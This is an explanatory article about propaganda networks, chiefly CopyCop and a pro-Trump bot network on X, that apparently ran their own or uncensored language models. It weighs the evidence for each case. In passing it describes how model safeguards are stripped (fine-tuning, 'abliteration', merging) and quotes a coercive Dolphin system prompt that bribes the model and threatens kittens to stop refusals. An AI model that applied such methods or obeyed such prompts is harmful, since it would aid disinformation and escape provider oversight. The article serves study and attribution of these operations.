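# Influence operations that ran their own open-weight language models

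## What it means for a propaganda network to run its own language model

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political groups and firms for hire run such operations, mostly online, through fake accounts and fake news sites that need a great deal of text. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can write that text in many languages for a fraction of a writer's wage.

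Most people use a language model through the company that makes it, but some propaganda networks have reportedly switched to running one on their own machines. The best documented is CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of fake news sites. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, links the network's articles to altered copies of Meta's Llama 3 model on servers that the operators control.

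When a propaganda network uses an AI company's language model, the company can read the network's requests and close its account. If the network runs the model itself, no AI company can do either, and anyone who wants to know what it is using has to work that out from the outside.

### Commercial services and self-hosted models

A trained language model is a large file of numbers called parameters. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model.

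OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the files of their leading models. With a commercial AI service like theirs, a customer types a request on the company's website or sends it through a programming interface (API), and the company's computers run the model and return the text. According to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), this lets the company track how customers use the model, restrict who can use it and for what purpose, and supervise fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples to change how it behaves.

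Meta, Alibaba, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek have published the files of many of their models. Anyone can download these open-weight models and self-host them, which means running them on hardware they own or rent, so that no AI company sees the requests. The hardware is not much of an obstacle. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study in the journal *Future Internet*, the most common size among altered open-weight models is 8.1 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card.

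When a propagandist uses a model hosted by an AI company, the company can close the propagandist's accounts. The propagandist may open new ones, but doing so takes time and risks a second discovery. A developer can't disable copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If Meta withdrew Llama 3, every existing copy would still work. If the propagandist runs the model on a rented server, the hosting company can shut the server down, but someone first has to tell the company what it is being used for.

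Self-hosting also changes what evidence is available. A commercial service can keep the requests themselves, with times and account details, and the company can match a published article to the request that produced it. Such records are about the best evidence available, but only the company holds them, and outsiders mostly have to take its word. With a self-hosted model, the requests stay on the operator's machine. The download leaves little evidence either. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files, publishes download counts for each model but not for each user, and third parties who repost a model often let people download it without logging in.

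### What makes a model "uncensored"

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse certain requests. This training changes the model's parameters, and anyone with a copy of them can change them again. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that third parties have altered so that it rarely refuses.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual methods. One is to fine-tune the model on examples that contain no refusals or on examples of harmful answers. Another, "abliteration", removes a particular direction in the model's internal activity that refusals have been found to depend on, so the model loses most of its ability to refuse. People also merge the parameters of an altered model with those of other models. These changes to a downloaded model are permanent, whereas a jailbreak is a cleverly worded request that gets an ordinary model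 to misbehave once, and a company can patch its service against it.

Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using 2024 technology. A propagandist can avoid even that expense, because other people have already put such modified models online for free.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports a search of model names and descriptions on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored". After filtering, the search yielded 8,608 repositories (a repository usually holds one model) from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025, with about 43 million recorded downloads in total. About half of the repositories, 4,386, derived from Llama models. Because that share is so large, someone with no evidence about which uncensored model an operation used would guess a Llama, which matters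 when judging an investigator's claim that it was one.

The author then tested 20 altered models, with 5 unaltered ones for comparison, on 50 unsafe requests. These ranged from phishing scripts to racial stereotypes, and some bear directly on propaganda, such as one for a convincing news article falsely reporting that the European Parliament has voted to ban renewable energy. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified the answers. On 300 answers that the author also classified by hand, the two sets of classifications matched 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. On average, the unaltered models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the requests, and the altered models with 80.0%.

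The gap is so wide that it probably isn't an accident of the sample, but the study tested only 20 of 8,608 models and favoured large, recent ones. The smallest of the 20 has about 14 billion parameters, whereas the Llama variants that Recorded Future connects with CopyCop have 8 billion. Compliance did not depend on size within the range tested, so the result may well hold for 8-billion-parameter models, but the study did not include any that small. Llama derivatives were also among the least compliant of the altered models.

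Even models that nobody had altered complied with about 30% of the requests for misinformation aimed at the European Union. That figure comes from only a handful of requests, but it is plausible, because a request to rewrite an article in a more critical tone looks much like ordinary editing. A propagandist can therefore get some of what he wants from a model with its safeguards intact, and propaganda on a website doesn't prove that an uncensored model wrote it.

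### Three questions to ask of every case

"CopyCop writes its articles with a self-hosted Llama model" sounds like one claim. It contains three, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Was the text machine-written?
2. Where did the model run?
3. Which model was it?

Proof that Llama 3 wrote a batch of fake news articles doesn't show that the operators ran the model themselves. They could have, since its weights are open, but hosting companies also run Llama on their own computers and sell access by the request. A propagandist who buys this access is in much the same position as a customer of OpenAI, because another company's computers receive his requests and that company can cut him off. Renting a bare server and installing a model on it, however, counts as self-hosting.

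If the model is an uncensored Llama, the network is more likely to be hosting it itself. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large reseller of access to models, in October 2025. Yet Lin and colleagues searched directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, many of them for erotic role-play or hacking. (They define "uncensored" more broadly, to include models that never had safeguards, and counted 11,598 on Hugging Face.) Few of these applications look suited to producing thousands of news articles, but their existence means that using an uncensored model isn't proof of self-hosting.

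A server set up for chatting with a language model shows that somebody could run a model there, but not which model was on it or whether that model wrote a particular article. An operation may also use more than one tool, such as a commercial service for translation and its own machine for everything that the service would refuse.

### The kinds of evidence

Investigators of self-hosted models have had five kinds of evidence to work with.

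| Evidence | Was the text machine-written? | Where did the model run? | Which model was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked model text | Yes, for the article that contains it | No | A hint at most |
| Servers and login pages | No | Yes, if something ties the server to the operation | Only if the page names the model |
| Internal documents | Yes, if genuine | Yes, if genuine | Yes, if genuine and specific |
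| Operators' statements | Yes, if truthful | Yes, if truthful | Yes, if truthful and specific |
| Statistical tests of text | Yes, with some rate of error | No | Sometimes, among the models compared |

Leaked model text means instructions, notes or replies from the model that an operator has left in a published article by mistake. In June 2025 an article on Silver City News, one of CopyCop's sites, ended by saying that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary" of the original. Such a sentence is very strong evidence of machine writing, but it doesn't show which model was used or whose computer it ran on, because many models produce similar sentences. Leaked text sometimes includes the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training data. This is weak evidence of which model was used, since models often misstate their own cutoff.

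By contrast, a server's address and the names registered to it can lead to a person, and a login page can reveal what kind of software it runs. But this evidence doesn't link the server to the text, so an investigator who has connected the same man to a machine-written article and a model server may still have to infer that the server produced the article. That inference is often reasonable, but it is weaker if he has other projects that could explain the server.

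Documents and statements are the only evidence in the table that can answer all three questions at once, so they are valuable but also easy to rely on too much. Documents can be forged. Operators boast, and those who know that researchers are listening have reasons to name the wrong tool or make a crude setup sound sophisticated. Their statements are strongest as evidence when they match something the operators revealed by accident.

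Statistical tests can compare the wording of a suspect text with the output of known models, without a leak or a source inside the operation. In 2026, researchers tried a rewriting test of this kind on CopyCop's articles. However, these tests can only choose among the models included in the comparison. If the model that wrote the text is missing, the test may attribute the text to the most closely related model on the list.

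### How sure is "very likely"?

Since the evidence is mostly indirect, the reports are full of words such as "likely". In Recorded Future's reports these words have fixed meanings. The company uses them in line with Intelligence Community Directive 203, the rules that US intelligence agencies follow when they write up their judgments. The text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies. It gives seven steps, each with a synonym and a band of probability:

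| Term | Synonym | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" is weaker than it sounds, since a judgment at the bottom of that band is wrong 45% of the time. The directive also separates likelihood, which is about the event, from confidence, which is about the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood.

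Recorded Future's wording on CopyCop shows why the three questions need to be kept separate. Its analysts call it "almost certain" that the operators use language models to rewrite news articles, and "very likely" that they host the models themselves. For the exact model, the analysts use "likely" and, in one place, "potentially", a word to which the directive assigns no probability range. A headline about "CopyCop's Llama 3" therefore presents the least certain of these judgments as if it were almost certain.

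Combining the claims lowers the odds further. To use invented numbers, a reader who thinks self-hosting is 90% likely, and a particular model 70% likely if the network does self-host, should give the two together only 63%. The probability bands only translate words into numbers. When an analyst writes "very likely", the reader learns how confident the analyst is but still has to check whether the evidence justifies that confidence.

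### What researchers expected in January 2023

Goldstein and colleagues, from Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI, considered much of this before any case of a propaganda network with its own model was publicly known. Drawing on an October 2021 workshop with 30 specialists, they divided an AI-assisted influence operation into four steps: somebody builds a capable model, the propagandists get access to it, they spread the text, and the audience believes it. Defenders can intervene at any step.

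In September 2022, the most capable language models were either private or behind interfaces that their makers could monitor. The largest openly downloadable model had 175 billion parameters, while the largest private models were two to three times that size. Restricting access therefore looked like a promising way to hinder propagandists, but Goldstein and colleagues were not very reassured. They pointed out that a weaker public model, fine-tuned for one job, could probably do that job remarkably well, at far less than the cost of training a large model from scratch. A researcher had already fine-tuned a downloadable model on posts from the message board 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 generated posts there.

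They judged that this kind of fine-tuning was likely feasible for any state and for many firms and wealthy individuals, though perhaps not for most individuals. The doubt about most individuals is now out of date. Most of the accounts that *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found sharing altered models in 2025 appear to belong to individual developers and small teams, and people who download the models don't need to know how to fine-tune them.

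Goldstein and colleagues listed as a critical unknown whether propagandists would bother to adapt a model or would simply use a general one. The countermeasures they surveyed included stricter usage rules at AI companies and new norms about which models to release. Usage rules can't stop a propagandist from running a model they have already downloaded. Goldstein and colleagues also warned that social media platforms would find it hard to tell whether a campaign used a language model unless AI developers helped to trace the text to one. A developer can check its logs if the text came from its commercial service, but Meta has no logs of what a copy of Llama writes on a server in Moscow.

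## How CopyCop moved from commercial AI services to its own server, 2023 to January 2025

CopyCop grew out of DCWeekly, a website that posed as a small Washington newspaper. The site was traced to John Mark Dougan, a former US marine and Florida sheriff's deputy who had fled to Moscow in 2016. In late 2023 it was probably using an OpenAI model to rewrite other people's news. A year later the US government said that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, had helped to pay for a server that gave the network its own AI tools. The evidence that this server existed is fairly good, but the operators' reasons for wanting it are much less clear, and neither of the two main sources names the model that ran on it.

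### A newspaper that rewrote Fox News

Linvill and Warren (2023), two Clemson University researchers, give the most detailed early account of DCWeekly in *Infektion's Evolution*. They found that when the site came online in April 2021, it shared an internet address with Dougan's personal website, two sites selling his books and a security firm called Falcon Eye Tech. An early ownership record for the domain gave the name "Mark Dugan".

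DCWeekly began by copying about 400 stories a week for over a year, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the American right-wing site The Gateway Pundit. It apparently used software that replaced the source's web address with its own. The swap caused errors, and some articles mistakenly introduced Jim Hoft, who founded The Gateway Pundit, as the founder of DCWeekly.

On 20 September 2023 a new kind of story began to appear, with over a hundred published a day. The stories were about 200 words long and their text matched nothing else on the web, but most used the same pictures as a Fox News story from the same day. Linvill and Warren suspected that a language model was rewriting Fox News stories, and stray model output left in some of the text supported this. They estimated that under 1% of the stories contained such output. Some of those ended with a note saying that the article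 left out any mention of Fox News, as instructed. Three others ended with a "score explanation" that gave the story 75 for importance, so the operators were apparently also using a model to choose what to rewrite.

One article from that first day credited "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". This is the best public evidence of which model DCWeekly used in 2023, but it is fairly weak. Language models do not reliably give their own names correctly, and open-weight models trained on ChatGPT's answers have sometimes identified themselves as OpenAI's. The simplest explanation is still that DCWeekly used an OpenAI model.

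The leaks also show little sign that refusals hindered the operators much, so they may not have needed an uncensored model. They asked for a cynical tone, friendly to Republicans and hostile to NATO, and mostly got it. One refusal appeared in an article of 19 October about explosions in Ukraine, which ended with a note that the text was neutral and did not follow the "biased preferences" in the instructions. Linvill and Warren found several more notes describing articles as impartial, but couldn't tell whether the model had refused to add a slant or the operators hadn't asked for one. On the first day the model had added too much slant, turning a routine hurricane report into an exposé of Fox's "exploitative coverage" of the storm.

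The rewritten news was camouflage for a few invented stories. In late November 2023 DCWeekly reported that Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had used American aid to buy two yachts for $75 million. The BBC found in *How pro-Russian 'yacht' propaganda influenced US debate over Ukraine aid* (2023) that both yachts were still for sale, but a member of Congress had already shared the claim. The BBC, which worked with the Clemson researchers, also traced part of the site to a server in Moscow. Dougan replied that he had sold DCWeekly for $3,000 several years earlier, did not remember the buyer and had lost the paperwork.

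Exposure did the operation little harm. The Clemson researchers, writing in the online magazine Lawfare, called DCWeekly "a relatively replaceable part" of the Russian influence effort, and within a few months the site had a dozen sister sites.

### From a dozen sites to more than a hundred

The name CopyCop comes from *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*, a report published on 9 May 2024 by Insikt Group, Recorded Future's research division. The report covers a dozen connected sites with names such as the Miami Chronicle and the London Crier. Excluding DCWeekly, the sites had published over 19,000 articles by March 2024, and each seemed to upload new material automatically every hour.

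More than 90 articles on one site still contained the instruction to rewrite them from a conservative stance against Emmanuel Macron's government in France. Other leaked instructions listed the people and countries the model should portray favorably, including Donald Trump and Russia, and those it should attack.

Recorded Future thought it "very likely" that the operators were using OpenAI's models. It based this judgment on "many additional markers" in the articles but didn't say what they were, so other researchers can't check it. One phrase it quotes, "an AI language model", is typical of ChatGPT in that period but not unique to it.

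The operators were already moving other parts of the business onto software they ran themselves. They measured traffic to their sites with Matomo, an open-source program on their own server, where most publishers would use Google Analytics. Around 31 March 2024 they opened a video site, also on open-source software, and filled it partly with copies of Dougan's YouTube videos. A few days later they opened a discussion forum, which they advertised as immune to US subpoenas. YouTube removed Dougan's channel sometime that spring, so he had reason to plan for losing services. A private AI server would fit this pattern, but nothing in the May report indicates that one existed yet.

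CopyCop began registering new domains in bulk the day after the report came out. According to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (24 June 2024), the network added 120 websites and registered nearly all of their domains between 10 and 12 May. The expansion had begun before the report, although the timing makes it look like a reaction. On 7 May, McKenzie Sadeghi, an analyst at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, noticed that the Boston Times, one of the known sites, was redirecting visitors to a new site whose domain dated from 30 April. A security researcher connected that site to 22 more domains, all still empty. In *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* (2024), Sadeghi counted 132 new domains between 6 and 12 May and 167 in total.

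Having learned from their exposure, the operators also put most of the new sites on servers rented from DigitalOcean, an American hosting company. They stopped using Matomo, which had given them detailed figures on their traffic, because Recorded Future had used it to find the earlier sites. A language model almost certainly wrote the biographies of the new sites' 1,041 invented journalists.

Recorded Future found fewer traces of AI in the new articles and took this as a sign that the operators were hiding their use of it. Either a change of model or a simple filter that deletes telltale sentences could explain the drop, so it doesn't establish when the network stopped using OpenAI, and the June report doesn't name a model.

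### Who was behind the network

In spring 2024 nobody outside CopyCop could say who was paying for it. The New York Times had linked the sites to what remained of the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, and a French official told Sadeghi that Dougan's network belonged to an operation that Prigozhin had once funded. Recorded Future found little evidence of a Prigozhin connection beyond the sites' promotion of a foundation he had financed. It called Russian government support for CopyCop only "a realistic possibility". Sadeghi looked for a financial link to the state but found no solid proof.

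On 23 October 2024, two weeks before the US presidential election, The Washington Post published *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*, by Catherine Belton. The article was based on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service had obtained and shared with the newspaper to demonstrate Russian interference through Dougan. Most of the documents cover March 2021 to August 2024.

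The documents suggest a link to the GRU. Dougan's main contact was Valery Korovin, who runs the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow institute founded by the far-right ideologue Alexander Dugin. In 2019 Korovin wrote to Russia's Defence Ministry proposing "an internet war against the U.S. on its territory". By March 2021 he was describing himself and Dougan as one team. The CGE's deputy director, known there as Yury Khoroshevsky, was a GRU officer whose real name was Yury Khoroshenky. Two European security officials, speaking anonymously, said he belonged to the GRU's Unit 29155.

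According to the documents, Khoroshenky paid money directly into Dougan's bank account in Moscow from April 2022. The GRU first hired Dougan for more traditional propaganda rather than his AI work, since the payments began more than a year before DCWeekly started using AI to rewrite Fox News articles. Khoroshenky once wanted Dougan and other foreign reporters to publish within an hour that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries in Ukraine, and he promised bonuses.

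### The AI generator and the server

In the Post's account, AI first comes up in mid-2023, when Dougan told Korovin that he was using it to fill DCWeekly with translated Russian news and to give the articles a tone critical of NATO, and called the quality "superlative". This fits the evidence Linvill and Warren had found from outside the operation, which included an apparent AI translation on the site dated 2 May 2023. The match only modestly supports the documents' authenticity, because the Clemson findings had been public since December 2023 and a forger could have read them.

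The Post reports that Dougan's sites began to have difficulty reaching Western AI systems in spring 2024. He needed an "AI generator", which the newspaper describes as a tool for creating text, photos and video. He lobbied Korovin for money to build a powerful server that would generate AI content and end his dependence on Western technology. Some of Khoroshenky's payments came after the trouble had started. The server went into operation that summer and allowed Dougan to add more sites and restart one whose domain had been blocked.

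The article gives no sums of money, does not describe the hardware, and does not name the model. It also doesn't explicitly say that the AI generator was a language model, though it presumably wrote text, since the network published thousands of articles. If the model was Llama 3, as investigators later concluded, the network still depended on Western technology, but no Western company could cut off its access.

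The Post also quotes Clint Watts, the head of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, who believed Dougan knew that producing more in-house made him less likely to be detected or cut off from outside services. This is a sensible explanation of Dougan's motive, but it is Watts's opinion and doesn't come from the documents.

Sadeghi told the Post that the new server had led to an explosion of output and an increase in the number of sites. The dates don't fit this very well, because by her own count the operators had registered more than a hundred domains in early May, before the server went into operation. She also pointed to the network's audience, which had grown from 37.7 million views in May to 64 million in October, but both figures are running totals since September 2023, which can only go up. If the counts are comparable, the network got roughly 4 to 5 million views a month before 19 May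 and 5 to 6 million a month after it, a small increase for the last months of an election campaign. Most of those views probably went to human-made fakes. As of early June, Recorded Future had seen almost nobody share the AI-written articles on social media, apart from those on one French-language site.

### Dougan's denials

Dougan told the Post that DCWeekly and the other sites weren't his, that he didn't know Korovin or Khoroshenky, that nobody sent him money, and that someone must have fabricated the documents. He added that if, "hypothetically", the sites were his, he would only be responding in kind. Korovin called the claims mostly "absurd and ridiculous", and Dugin denied any tie to the GRU. Khoroshenky did not respond.

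Dougan's denials have changed. In December 2023 he told the BBC that he had sold DCWeekly years before. In March 2024, after the New York Times wrote about the newer sites, he published a rebuttal on DCWeekly itself. Recorded Future noted that in it he said he owned the new domains and denied only that they were part of a Russian operation. On 31 March he told Sadeghi to wait for the news that Zelensky had bought Highgrove, King Charles's country house. The London Crier published that story within days.

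It is therefore hard to believe that he had nothing to do with the sites. But even if he lied about running them, he could still be telling the truth when he says the documents are forged.

### Who cut off access in spring 2024?

It is not publicly known whether any company cut Dougan off from Western AI systems. The Post mentions only "difficulty accessing" them. The specific problems it describes involved web domains. The Chicago Chronicle's domain was blocked, and Dougan had to find a new one for DCWeekly.

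Sadeghi had seen the Chicago Chronicle go offline in early 2024, after about two weeks. Liquidnet, the site's domain registrar, confirmed that the same customer had other domains with it but wouldn't tell her why this one was suspended. Because the suspension applied to the domain, a self-hosted AI model would not have kept the site online.

CopyCop had probably been using OpenAI's models, so OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the AI provider involved in its trouble. The Russian accounts that OpenAI said in October 2024 it had banned, which were writing articles with ChatGPT, belonged to a different network. *Operation “Stop News”* (2024), OpenAI's report on that network, says it looked like the work of a marketing firm.

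Dougan could also have lost access without being banned. He told the BBC that payment platforms had dropped him because of the sanctions on Russia, and a paid AI account lapses if its owner can't pay. OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, so he would have needed a workaround from the start, and it could have stopped working.

Whatever happened, the network kept publishing articles. On 17 May two of the new sites published rewritten versions of an Epoch Times story from the day before. In May and early June Recorded Future found over 250 articles on 58 sites with "Special Report" and a two-digit number in their headlines, which it took for leftovers from a language model. If the new server only started work in the summer, the network was getting its text from somewhere else until then. Perhaps the trouble affected only some accounts, or the operators switched to another commercial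 service, or they were already running a smaller model themselves. Any of these would complicate the explanation that a propagandist built his own AI because an AI company had banned him.

### The Treasury sanctions

On 31 December 2024 the US government imposed sanctions on the CGE and Korovin for interfering in the election. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* (2024), the CGE had built a server to host generative AI tools and the content made with them. The Treasury said that the GRU helped pay to build and maintain the server, to maintain a network of at least 100 fake news sites, and to rent the apartment where the server stood.

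The server could plausibly have been kept in an apartment, since a small model doesn't need a data centre. The Treasury does not say which city the apartment is in. Moscow is the natural guess, but the apartment could also be in the United States, because the GRU gave money for the server, the websites and the rent to both the CGE and "a network of U.S.-based facilitators", according to the Treasury. The Treasury names neither the facilitators nor Dougan.

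The Treasury says the CGE wanted its own server to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block its activity. This differs from the concern reported in the Post, since the Treasury doesn't mention any loss of access to AI. Both explanations may be true, because the server seems to have been used for both web hosting and AI. The Treasury says it stored content as well as AI tools, and the Post says Dougan used it to restart a blocked site.

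The Treasury's explanation is still hard to reconcile with Recorded Future's finding in June that the operators had just put most of their new sites on rented American servers. They may have regarded the websites as disposable. If DigitalOcean shuts a site down, the operators can put a copy online elsewhere, as long as the machine producing the articles is safe. That would explain why they kept the AI tools in an apartment and the websites in the United States, but nobody has published evidence that they reasoned this way.

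| | The Washington Post, 23 October 2024 | U.S. Department of the Treasury, 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated basis | Over 150 documents from a European intelligence service | None given |
| Source of the money | A GRU officer, with further support from the CGE | The GRU, with Korovin coordinating |
| The server | In operation from summer 2024 | In an apartment, no date given |
| Reason for building it | Difficulty reaching Western AI systems | Foreign web hosts would block the activity |
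| Dougan named? | Yes | No |
| Sums of money | Not given | Not given |
| Model | Not named | Not named |

### Two sources or one?

The Post's article and the Treasury's release may not be fully independent sources, because their wording is so similar. The Post describes Unit 29155 as the part of the GRU that oversees "sabotage, political interference operations and cyberwarfare targeting the West". Ten weeks later, the Treasury described the GRU unit behind the CGE in the same words, apart from a comma. The Post reported that the CGE "subsidized and directed" Dougan, and the Treasury wrote that the CGE "directs and subsidizes" the making of deepfakes. This seems very unlikely to be a coincidence. Whoever drafted the release had probably read the article, or else both texts draw on the same briefing.

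The Treasury had information that isn't in the article, such as the apartment and the American facilitators. This may have come from US intelligence, which would make it independent corroboration, or from the same 150 documents, which the European service could have given to Washington as well as to the Post. In the second case, nearly everything known about the server would depend on documents from one agency, and if those were doctored, both accounts would be wrong.

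Outside evidence gives the documents some support. Before they became public, Linvill and Warren, the BBC, NewsGuard and Recorded Future had tied the sites to Dougan and shown that a model was writing articles for them. A forger would have had to make the documents fit these findings. The US government was also willing to impose sanctions based on this story or one very like it. The AI server's existence seems likely, and probably very likely, but none of the outside evidence from 2023 and 2024 shows the server itself.

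When Recorded Future wrote about CopyCop again in 2025, it credited the Post and the Treasury with establishing the links between Dougan, the CGE and the GRU, and said the GRU "reportedly" helped fund the self-hosted models. Its report relies on those two sources and doesn't independently confirm the funding.

The Post and the Treasury mainly add that the network had AI tools on its own machine by late 2024. Neither links a particular article to that machine, so the network could have kept using commercial services as well. Neither indicates which model was on the machine, and investigators had to work that out in 2025 from other evidence.

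## A network of political bots on X reported to use an uncensored Llama model, 2024

In the summer of 2024, a network of automated accounts on X apparently switched from an OpenAI model to Dolphin, an uncensored Llama model. The accounts posed as American conservatives and argued about the coming election. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, counted at least 686 accounts and over 130,000 posts. The researchers recognized the model from remarks the accounts posted by mistake.

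There is fairly good evidence that the network used Dolphin, but no published evidence that it used a Llama version or that the operators ran the model on their own machine. Dolphin is a family of models, and only some of them derive from Meta's Llama. Linvill and Warren never mention Llama, and the two web pages they cite about Dolphin both describe versions made from Mistral models.

### How the network worked

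Every post was a reply to a real user. The accounts had an average of 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake, so hardly anyone would have seen an ordinary post. A reply appears under the other user's post and reaches some of that user's readers. The accounts did not respond if anyone answered, so the model only had to write single replies.

The accounts had European-sounding names and often had pictures of Trump, Christian symbols, soldiers or traditional families. A minority had biographies, such as "Christ is King!" or "Girl Mom :)". Many banner images matched the profile pictures, a sign of some care in the design. Many of the accounts' replies were about baseball, hockey and other sports, probably to make them look like ordinary fans.

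The political replies mostly gave opinions and rarely contained outright falsehoods. They supported Trump and attacked Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and four Democratic senators (Tammy Baldwin, Sherrod Brown, Bob Casey and Jon Tester). They also opposed a World Health Organization pandemic treaty and supported North Carolina's voter identification law.

The network also took sides in two Republican primaries. It posted over 1,200 times about Ohio's Senate primary in March, supporting Frank LaRose against Bernie Moreno. It posted over 2,800 times about a House primary in Arizona in July, supporting Blake Masters against Abraham Hamadeh. Moreno and Hamadeh both won.

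By mid-September the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost for every 53 posts and one like for every 42. A typical post got several dozen views. At 40 views per post, the total would be about five million. In *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (Axios, 2024), Linvill said that AI posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year. A spokesperson for Hamadeh, one of the network's targets, told NBC News that critical messages poured in whenever Hamadeh posted on X, and that the campaign didn't know whom to report them to.

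### How the researchers found the accounts

The spokesperson's comments come from Kevin Collier's *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, the NBC News article that made the network public on 16 October 2024. The article also gives the best description of the researchers' method. They identified many of the accounts from model output posted by mistake, in which the supposed voter referred to being an AI. They linked the accounts to one another by comparing metadata, what the replies said and whom they replied to. Sometimes several accounts repeatedly attacked the same targets together.

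Linvill and Warren don't specify which metadata they used, so outsiders can't fully check the grouping. Kai-Cheng Yang, a Northeastern University researcher who had no part in the study, reviewed it for NBC News and supported its findings. He pointed out that the accounts often invented hashtags, as ChatGPT does when asked for a tweet. One of these, #VoteFrankLaRose, had appeared in only one other post on X, from 2018. This is good evidence that a language model wrote the replies, but it does little to identify which one.

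A network that deleted its model's stray output before posting would have been much harder to find by searching for leaked text, so the known cases probably involve more careless operators than the undetected ones.

### The evidence for a change of model

On 7 May 2024 one of the accounts replied to Senator Brown, "I'm an AI language model trained by OpenAI", and offered further help. This is the only leak that Linvill and Warren quote as evidence that the network used an OpenAI model. Dolphin might also have produced that sentence, because it began as an open imitation of Orca, a Microsoft model trained on answers from OpenAI's models. The network still probably used an OpenAI model in its first months. OpenAI declined to comment to Collier.

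There is much more evidence for Dolphin. Some replies contained phrases such as "Dolphin here!" and "Dolphin, the uncensored AI tweet writer". Others contained puzzling references to kittens, which the researchers traced to a blog post by Dolphin's developer, Eric Hartford. In the post, *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, Hartford published standing instructions meant to make the model even more obedient. He promised the model and its mother a cash tip for complying and threatened that kittens would die if it refused. He mentioned that the model occasionally added a comment assuring the user that no kittens had been harmed.

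The network's accounts made similar comments. One posted a refusal to write a tweet, followed by a note that this response "would save kittens and comply with the user's request". The operators had apparently copied Hartford's instructions, but the model still sometimes refused.

Other leaks reveal the operators' instructions. Replies ended with notes that the text took a right-wing perspective, stayed within the character limit, or avoided mentioning gambling or Israel, as instructed. DCWeekly's articles had ended with similar notes, so the notes are weak evidence of which model wrote the text.

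The date of the switch is also uncertain. Linvill and Warren put it in June 2024, but they don't date the Dolphin leaks they quote. One of these leaks is about the pandemic treaty, which the network was attacking in May. The operators may already have been using Dolphin then, alongside or instead of OpenAI's model. But the leak doesn't contain the name Dolphin, so it could also date from the OpenAI period, and the researchers could have assigned it to the wrong model.

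The network posted little until mid-June. Its output then rose sharply, with more than 1,000 replies about the presidential race on several days. The new model may have made this easier, but the first debate between Biden and Trump, in late June, would explain the rise just as well.

Nobody has published the operators' reason for switching. They may have wanted to avoid refusals, but the earlier model can't have refused very often, since the network posted over 1,200 times about the Ohio primary while apparently using OpenAI. They may also have switched because OpenAI closed their account or because they worried it would, but there is no evidence of either.

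### Does a signature identify a model?

Linvill and Warren write that they know the network used Dolphin because it "frequently signed its work". This is too confident, because Hartford's instructions begin by telling the model that its name is Dolphin, and another model given the same instructions might also call itself Dolphin and talk about kittens. The leaks therefore show that the operators used Hartford's text, but are only indirect evidence that they used his model. The operators could have given the text to an ordinary model in the hope that it would refuse less.

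The network still probably used Dolphin. Hartford wrote the instructions for Dolphin, and anyone who found them on his blog had also found a free uncensored model to use them with. The stray remarks also match a fault that Hartford himself had seen in Dolphin. But the most distinctive evidence in the case came from his instructions, which anyone could copy.

An experiment could strengthen the identification. The threat-intelligence company Alethea tried one on a later network of pro-Trump reply accounts, which it describes in *PromptPasta* (2025). One account had posted what looked like an error message from a language model. Alethea tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and other models, and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could return exactly the same message. Its researchers called the result "not conclusive". It rested on a single leaked message, and Gemini sometimes answered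 the same request without an error.

The equivalent test for the 2024 network would be to give Hartford's instructions to Dolphin and several other models and count how often each one mentions kittens or signs its replies. Linvill and Warren don't report doing this. If Dolphin were the only model that behaved like the accounts on X, their conclusion would be much better supported.

### Mistral or Llama?

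Even if the model was Dolphin, the name doesn't show which company's model it was based on, because Hartford makes each Dolphin by fine-tuning somebody else's open-weight model. One of the two pages that Linvill and Warren cite is about a version based on Mistral 7B. The other, Hartford's blog post, introduced a version based on Mistral's larger Mixtral 8x7B.

The instructions weren't tied to one version either. They also appear on the Hugging Face page for *Dolphin 2.6 Mistral 7b*, and an operator could have used them with a Dolphin derived from Llama. According to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*, Hartford had been releasing uncensored models based on Llama. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, early enough for a Dolphin version to be in use by June. The page for AnmolRaj90's *uncensored-dolphin-8b* shows that a Dolphin derived from Llama 3.1 also exists, but the network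 can't have switched to it in June because Meta didn't release Llama 3.1 until late July.

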